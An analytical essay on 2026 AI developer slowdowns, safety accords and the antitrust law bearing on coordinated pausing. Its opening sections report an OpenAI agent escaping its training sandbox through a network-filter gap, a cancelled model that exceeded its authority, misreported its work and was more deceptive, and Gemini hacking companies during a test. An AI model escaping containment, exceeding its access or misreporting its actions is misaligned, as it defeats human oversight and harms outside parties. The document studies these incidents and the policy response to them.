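On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its environment during training. It was meant to search an offline copy of the web but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In July, OpenAI had not noticed the break-in until it was over. The monitoring it expanded in August seems to have sped up detection, although containment failed again.

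OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. OpenAI also decided never to resume the run in which the escape happened. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, so the pause delayed research without immediately reducing sales.

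OpenAI announced its training pause on 25 September. On 17 November, Bloomberg described the pause as brief but also reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026, carried by Mint). The pause therefore ended within those 53 days, but outsiders cannot tell whether it lasted a few days or several weeks.

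On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

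This was OpenAI's most visible sacrifice, because a product it had planned to sell never appeared. But OpenAI still launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* noted. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision.

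### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

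1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
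4. **A committee of independent directors.** It oversees the system and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators.

The clause about hacking reflected recent incidents. On 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Four of the five signatories had disclosed such incidents by then.

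*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no penalties. It also has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Outsiders can check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee if it names them. To judge whether the controls work, they would need the auditor's findings, which none of the four layers requires anyone to publish.

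The accord also doesn't limit the pace of AI development, so a company could put all four layers in place and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Its teams must make sure the company fixes problems, but the four layers don't require it to stop training in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so signing probably changed little for them. The signatories did accept that Congress might later turn the commitments into law.

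### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

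Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also held back the general release of some new models, and Amodei described the combined effect as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

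None of this depended on rivals doing the same, whereas in June Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did too, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter. But Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready, and the article points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see pretraining begin.

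There is some independent reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone the run. Its listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, already disclosed that the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, as Tech Trenches concedes. METR's embedded staff could also confirm the dates if Anthropic let them see its training plans.

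Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police, because a better way of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful.

Amodei also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. Regulators could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own rule requires. The longer wait makes commercial sense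 because a company loses far less by waiting if its rivals must wait too.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and called on other developers to commit to the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

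Pachocki had prepared the ground on 22 November. He proposed that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token. If a model gives a passage of *n* tokens a probability *p*, its perplexity is

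*p*^(−1/*n*)

A lower figure means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies' models. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1/256, but one divides it into four tokens and the other into eight. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predict the sentence equally well. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit of text, but they would also need test passages that none of their models had seen in training.

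Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki acknowledged the problem of comparison, and also that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at reasoning and at acting as an agent, and OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August. A limit based mainly on perplexity might have missed the danger, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

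OpenAI committed to publishing its own perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal does not set the first limit, name a body to check compliance, or specify a penalty for breaking the rules. It also gives governments no specific role, although OpenAI had argued in June that governments should set the rules. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard, but he wants the law to enforce the limits.

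### Whether development slowed

The pauses did not produce a visible gap in new models.

| Date in 2026 | Slowdown | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks | – |
| 3 September | – | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | – | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses training again and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | – |
| 12 October | – | Meta's Muse Wonder |
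| 9 November | – | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | – | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic postpones pretraining | – |

Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 while its next pretraining run was on hold. Google also launched a flagship model in November. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's expansion. Meta introduced its most capable models to date less than two weeks after signing the accord.

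These launches are a poor test of whether the pauses worked, because companies had probably done much of the training before slowing down. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is more informative because it covered unreleased models. The doubling of speed that METR found was on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thought AI help with the research probably caused most of it.

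METR's access ended on 29 October, so its estimate cannot be used to measure the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay, but it does show that a delay of that length could achieve little by itself. If progress ran at twice its earlier speed for 26 weeks but stopped completely for six of them, the company would still make 40 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace, about one and a half times what it used to make in 26 weeks. Anthropic's delay stopped much less work than that, because it postponed only one stage of one model's development.

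A better test would compare what happened with what the companies would otherwise have done, but their original schedules are private. The companies also continued other work during the pauses. OpenAI trained on a smaller scale in August, and staff who cannot start a large run may spend the time improving its training method. The run would then begin later but produce a stronger model. New models are also delayed for ordinary reasons, such as chip shortages or disappointing results. A company whose model would have been late anyway can still truthfully say that it used the extra time for safety.

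The effect on rivals is just as uncertain, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have delayed its run if OpenAI had not paused first. Most of these companies had suffered similar incidents and faced the same political pressure, so they might have slowed at about the same time without influencing one another. The clearest effects of the pauses may appear only in 2027, when models from the postponed runs come out, and even then outsiders will not know when those models would otherwise have launched.

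### Why the companies slowed down

The incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best. Each pause followed an escape, and OpenAI tied resuming work to new security measures. On this reading, OpenAI paused to repair its systems, which it would have had to do even if it had no interest in a slower industry. The incidents explain Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei wrote that none of Anthropic's own incidents had prompted it.

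Stock market plans are another possible motive, since both companies were preparing to sell shares when the pauses began. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing, although its disappointing finances could also explain the postponement. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented its delay as a risk to investors before the listing and as leadership on safety afterwards. But if Anthropic had wanted the delay to help sell its shares, it would probably have advertised it before they began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

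The companies may also have been responding to possible regulation. Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Amodei's first essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. OpenAI's preference for standards agreed between companies fits this explanation well, but Anthropic's request for regulators who could block its own training fits less well, unless Anthropic expected strict laws anyway and hoped to influence them.

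These motives are compatible with sincere concern. Many of the people who made the decisions had signed the employees' statement, and OpenAI gave up a finished model and some weeks of research while it was losing money. But OpenAI's largest concessions followed visible failures, and Anthropic's came while it remained among the leaders. The events show that developers will accept delays of several weeks without an agreement, but they are much weaker evidence that any developer would accept a delay long enough to make it fall behind its competitors.

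### Those who wanted less, and those who wanted more

Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg did not accept the call to slow down. All three still signed the accord two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay. They could do so without changing their position because the accord did not limit speed. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose a limit, since developers that train fewer large models may need fewer of its chips. An agreement that included these signatories could go only as far as the least willing of them would accept.

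David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeals would look like an attempt to capture regulators or influence the election. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge, although it is much shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted.

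Mowshowitz objects from the opposite side, writing on thezvi that the American lead over China was large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposed. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since the argument about China would not apply. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would find out in time.

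## Antitrust law and coordination on safety

Amodei's plan for common standards and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would both require competitors to agree on how fast they improve their products. Such agreements are hard to defend under American antitrust law, even when they are well meant. Each company may still slow down on its own, so a developer's legal risk depends heavily on whether it agreed with its rivals to slow down or merely did so at the same time.

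### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in a guide to agreements on pacing AI.

Section 1 also requires an agreement. In the invented case, developer B can delay its model for ten weeks without breaking section 1 because it decided alone. C and D can each do the same after reading about B's delay. If the three agree on the delay during a call, that counts as an agreement even if nobody wrote it down and nobody could enforce it. Such an agreement can be illegal even though it may do little to slow a race.

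The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss (treble damages). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that state attorneys general are not bound by the federal government's decisions about whom to sue. A friendly administration therefore cannot guarantee that nobody will sue.

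### Where parallel conduct becomes an agreement

In antitrust law, conscious parallelism means rivals acting alike because each watches the others, without agreeing to. It does not violate section 1 by itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers sued the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T. These companies had mostly stayed out of one another's territories, and the subscribers claimed that they had agreed to do so. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint, holding that a complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough. Each company had an obvious reason to stay in its existing territory, where it had long been a monopolist.

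The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model would probably not violate this rule. Each paces its development because it sees the other doing the same and expects a race if it speeds up. As long as they only watch each other, they share an expectation but have not made an agreement.

Courts look for further evidence, called "plus factors", before they infer an agreement. Courts ask whether the companies had a motive to conspire, whether they communicated and about what, and whether each did something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. A sudden change of behaviour that market conditions don't explain also counts.

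The question about self-interest is awkward for a cautious developer because a costly delay is good evidence of sincerity about safety, but can also look like something no company would do without an assurance from its rivals. The company's best protection is to record its own reason for the delay at the time. For its August pause, OpenAI could cite the Hugging Face break-in and its own safety policy. Anthropic's November delay followed no such incident, but it did not depend on what rivals did.

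### Public statements that invite rivals to follow

Executives can exchange promises in public as well as in private. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients of each letter, and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had talked to one another. Each knew that the others had received the same letter and that the plan would work only if they all took part.

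Amodei's September essay was also an invitation that every rival could see, and the rival leaders Musk, Altman and Hassabis answered it within a day. But they endorsed only a general direction, whereas the distributors adopted specific terms. The essay's readers also included employees, the public and governments. Competitors can generally join in asking the government for new rules, even ones that would reduce competition, under a doctrine from a 1961 Supreme Court case about railway lobbying.

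Inviting a competitor to coordinate can cause legal trouble even if the competitor doesn't accept. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled the case, which the FTC had brought under its separate power to stop unfair methods of competition. Private plaintiffs cannot use that power.

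A developer is therefore safer announcing "we will delay this model until it passes our tests", which is a decision about its own product, than "we will delay if you do", which sounds like an offer. Unfortunately, the conditional statement is often more useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a company holds back only if it expects its rivals to hold back too, so it needs to tell them that it will delay if they do. Anthropic came close to such an offer in June, when it tied a slowdown to verified restraint by its rivals.

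### Why a safety defence is difficult

Once plaintiffs have proved an agreement, the court must decide how closely to examine it. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't consider their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing and dividing up markets are the classic examples. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, and a joint pause could count as one because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

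Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A safety argument can fail under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition, but the engineers were arguing that competition itself was harmful.

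Frontier developers who defended a pause by saying that racing is too dangerous would be making much the same argument. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., and jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. It treated the boycott as illegal *per se*, even though the lawyers' cause may have been good.

In the developers' favor, Felstead notes that courts may decline to apply the *per se* rule to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or to an industry that cannot offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Those people could not protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer, as an engineer's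 client could by choosing a more careful engineer.

Developers could also argue that safety makes their products better. Businesses may be unwilling to use agents that break into other companies' systems, so a shared test that prevents this could increase sales. This argument supports a shared test much better than a shared pause, because developers would still compete to pass the test first.

### Five kinds of cooperation

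The legal risk varies widely among the forms of cooperation that developers have tried or proposed.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data about attacks | Rule of reason, with an exemption for some cybersecurity information | Including launch dates or product plans |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Revealing commercial details of unreleased models |
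| A common safety standard | Usually rule of reason | Using it to exclude a rival or fix launch dates |
| An agreed release delay | Serious risk of *per se* illegality | Having no purpose beyond the delay |
| An agreed limit on training | Serious risk of *per se* illegality | Fixing everyone's pace of progress |

Developers already share data about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. B could probably rely on it to warn C about hackers trying to steal model weights. A warning that B's unreleased model could help design a biological weapon fits the Act's wording much less well. The exemption also expires unless Congress renews the Act.

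The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is the most useful law for joint testing. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover developers that jointly design tests for dangerous behaviour or exchange technical benchmarks, although it protects only ventures with a contract.

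Even so, uncertainty about antitrust law may already have limited joint safety work. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. A desire to protect trade secrets would also explain the choice.

A common standard is harder to classify under antitrust law because it may only describe a risk or may also restrict how companies respond. The shared scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies rates how serious a jailbreak is and leaves each company to decide what to do about it. Holland & Knight considers a stricter standard, under which a model that shows a certain dangerous ability must pass agreed safety checks before its developer can continue. Such a standard would begin to control when companies may develop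 and launch products. The NCRPA's protection for bodies that develop standards doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them.

If B, C and D agreed not to launch before a certain date, they would restrict what customers could buy. The NCRPA would not protect them, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. A limit on training applies earlier, when there may be no product to withhold, so the companies could argue that courts have too little experience with such limits to condemn them outright. But Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, whether it limits computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

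The law firm contrasts describing a joint project as a collective slowdown with describing it as a joint investment in safety research in which each developer sets its own timetable. An agreement that really left each company free to set its own pace would be much easier to defend, but the second description alone would not protect developers who had privately agreed on a timetable.

Felstead finds that antitrust risk also varies between versions of coordinated pausing, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a dangerous test result at one developer leads the others to pause similar work. The risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure. A contract between the companies is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. If a law required the pause, obeying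 it would not violate antitrust law.

The law therefore discourages the features that would make a joint pause work. To trust one another, B, C and D would need clear commitments, notice of dangerous results, checks on compliance and some consequence for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but the developers could break it much more easily.

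### The suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they seek treble damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

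The plaintiffs say the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They say the coordination began to take shape with the employees' statement in July, and that most of it took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders replied. Scripps News reports that they also claim the agreement reduces the value of paid subscriptions.

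The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down. They accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules, and they don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is nearly the same reasoning as in the engineers' case.

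The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written in his essay that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

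Using the waiver request this way seems unfair, since a careful company would ask about the law before acting. If courts accepted the argument, companies would have a reason to stop asking. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between competitors, which the subscribers in *Twombly* could not show. But the companies may have spent those weeks discussing tests and standards, which would not amount to an agreement to slow down.

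The plaintiffs give few details of the alleged agreement. They cannot point to a common date or limit in the leaders' replies, and OpenAI's first pause began before the essay, for reasons specific to OpenAI. An agreement can be illegal without being detailed, but the lack of detail here makes it easier for the companies to say that they only shared an opinion.

The plaintiffs may find harm even more difficult to prove. They would have to show that their subscriptions would have been better without the agreement, but Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The plaintiffs' best example may be OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI attributed the cancellation to the model's own faults and soon released a successor.

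A small loss per person could add up to large damages. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5% for three months. Each subscriber would have lost $3, so ten million subscribers would have lost $30 million, and treble damages would bring the total to $90 million. Plaintiffs who seek only an order against future conduct need to show a threatened loss rather than a past one, which may be easier to prove.

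SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and in mid-November the judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December, this was the latest reported ruling, and it did not decide whether the four companies had agreed to anything. If the complaint survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which may show much more clearly what the companies discussed.

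All four defendants also signed the White House accord eleven days after the suit began. The accord doesn't limit their pace, so signing it is weak evidence of the agreement the plaintiffs allege. The president's support doesn't make the companies immune, either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their joint effort to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence without proper legal authority.

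The developers also face legal pressure to do more. On 12 November, nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Both suits could succeed, because companies that slow down under a court order have not agreed with each other to do so.

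### A waiver, an exemption or new guidance

Scripps News reported that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to waive antitrust law for some discussions of safety. An agency could reduce the legal risk by promising not to sue over such discussions. But only Congress could protect the companies from private suits like *Buist*, and the plaintiffs in that case point out that Congress has passed no exemption for the companies.

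Altman said OpenAI welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements, but he did not think developers needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting to build confidence in their safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He was right about much of the work. OpenAI can strengthen its own safeguards and admit outside evaluators without any agreement with rivals, and properly designed joint testing is probably lawful already. But it would be risky for developers to agree to limit training without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Altman's position is therefore compatible with a call for an antitrust waiver if the waiver covers only the forms of cooperation that most resemble a cartel.

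Felstead proposes changing existing laws rather than creating a new system. Congress could amend the NCRPA to allow agreed restrictions on output when they respond to a specific danger, last a limited time, and follow a transparent process that regulators can review. A court would then have to weigh the benefits and harms of such a pause instead of condemning it outright, though it could still find the pause illegal. Congress would probably also have to let safety count as a benefit, or the companies could still lose under the reasoning in the engineers' case.

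A second option is to copy the cybersecurity exemption. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would allow companies to exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would make it much safer for B to warn C about a dangerous capability, but its wording does not clearly cover a promise by both to stop training.

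Any such bill would face resistance in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, according to Scripps News. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set danger thresholds, because they would no longer need to agree with one another. Amodei's 30 November proposal for a legally enforced pace would have the same advantage, but it too would depend on Congress.

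Agencies could act sooner by issuing guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would ordinarily not challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it.

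The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and now chairs the FTC, later said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark". In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They took comments until May but had published nothing new by July, according to AI Central.

Reviving the old safety zones would do little for a joint pause. A pause works best when all the leading developers join, but each one that joins raises the group's combined market share and leaves fewer independent efforts outside it, making the pause less likely to qualify. New guidance would have to address safety directly. Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favorable letter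 would give them some reassurance, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One doubted that, after the engineers' case, agencies could weigh safety against competition at all, and worried that allowing it would lead them to weigh many other social goals too. That expert still preferred guidance to a new law because guidance is easier for agencies to correct. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, which would avoid asking competitors to restrain one another.

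### The charge that safety is a cover for a cartel

Critics of an exemption fear that large developers would use it to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". AI Central explains that companies could abuse an exemption without lying about safety, because a company that helps set a testing threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. Established developers might choose tests they have already passed and a newcomer could not afford.

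Shared ownership adds to this concern. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, so several large companies profit when a nominal rival does well. These stakes may give the companies less reason to compete hard, though they don't prove an agreement.

The largest American carmakers presented their joint programme on pollution controls as a way to reduce smog sooner. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of using it to delay those controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. An antitrust exemption for AI developers would carry a similar danger if it let them agree on safeguards in private, because they could choose a low standard that saved all of them money.

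Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. An April analysis in ProMarket, summarised by AI Central, argued that this arrangement might violate section 1 because members shared sensitive technical information and had exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than anything publicly available. The analysis added that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting their models.

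This objection is weaker than the one to an agreed pause. A company can generally choose its own customers, and Anthropic seems to have decided by itself whom to admit. Plaintiffs would have a better case if the partners had jointly decided to keep their competitors out or had discussed their own product plans. This matters because the partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which compete in cloud computing, and Google also competes directly with Anthropic. The programme's later expansion makes it seem less exclusive, but those left out could still have lost business during the first two months.

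China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, criticized the proposed slowdown as exclusionary, calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as Tom's Hardware reported. Amodei wanted democratic countries to keep their lead over China, so the plan had an openly competitive purpose as well as a safety one. The US government may welcome that purpose, but a private plaintiff could use it to argue that the companies were protecting their position.

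An American waiver would also not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it without an agreement if they knowingly cooperate instead of competing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the same article permits cooperation that promotes technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are necessary. Joint research is most likely to help when the partners contribute complementary skills, according to an EU regulation quoted by Felstead. That reasoning favours shared safety research, but it would be harder to apply to a promise to stop training.

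## Separate action compared with joint action

Antitrust law makes agreeing to a pause risky, so developers need to know which dangers they can reduce separately and which require them to act together. That depends mainly on how their efforts combine, such as whether one company can solve a problem for everyone or one holdout can undo the work of all the others.

### How coordinated pausing would work

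The most detailed design for joint action is Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
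4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach set safety thresholds.

Suppose developer B is two months ahead of C when B's newest model fails a test. If B pauses alone for three months, it ends up a month behind, but if C pauses too, B keeps its lead and has less to lose by admitting the failure. C has less reason to support the scheme, because it must stop over a danger it did not create. It could also argue that its own model is not "similar".

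In June 2026, Anthropic published its conditions for a credible pause, which Felstead quotes. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In coordinated pausing, a failed test triggers the pause and meeting a safety threshold lifts it. Who adjudicates depends on which of its four versions developers adopt.

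| Version | What makes rivals pause | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Companies that the public cannot influence, and failures it never hears about |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | Companies outside the contract, and antitrust law |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | The auditor's mistakes, and confidentiality |
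| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | National borders, and slow legislation |

Public pressure has a poor record of stopping development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks none did because none could be confident that the others would follow.

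A contract would give developers more confidence, since an outside party would run the tests and the signatories would have to tell one another about failures. But a court is unlikely to enforce a contract that antitrust law forbids, so the contract might be no easier to enforce than the voluntary version, despite its clearer promises.

A shared auditor would have to tell developer C that developer B's model had failed, which evaluators' confidentiality terms in 2026 mostly prevent. Every developer would also depend on one organisation's judgement, so a single error by the auditor would lead them all to stop unnecessarily or to continue despite a danger.

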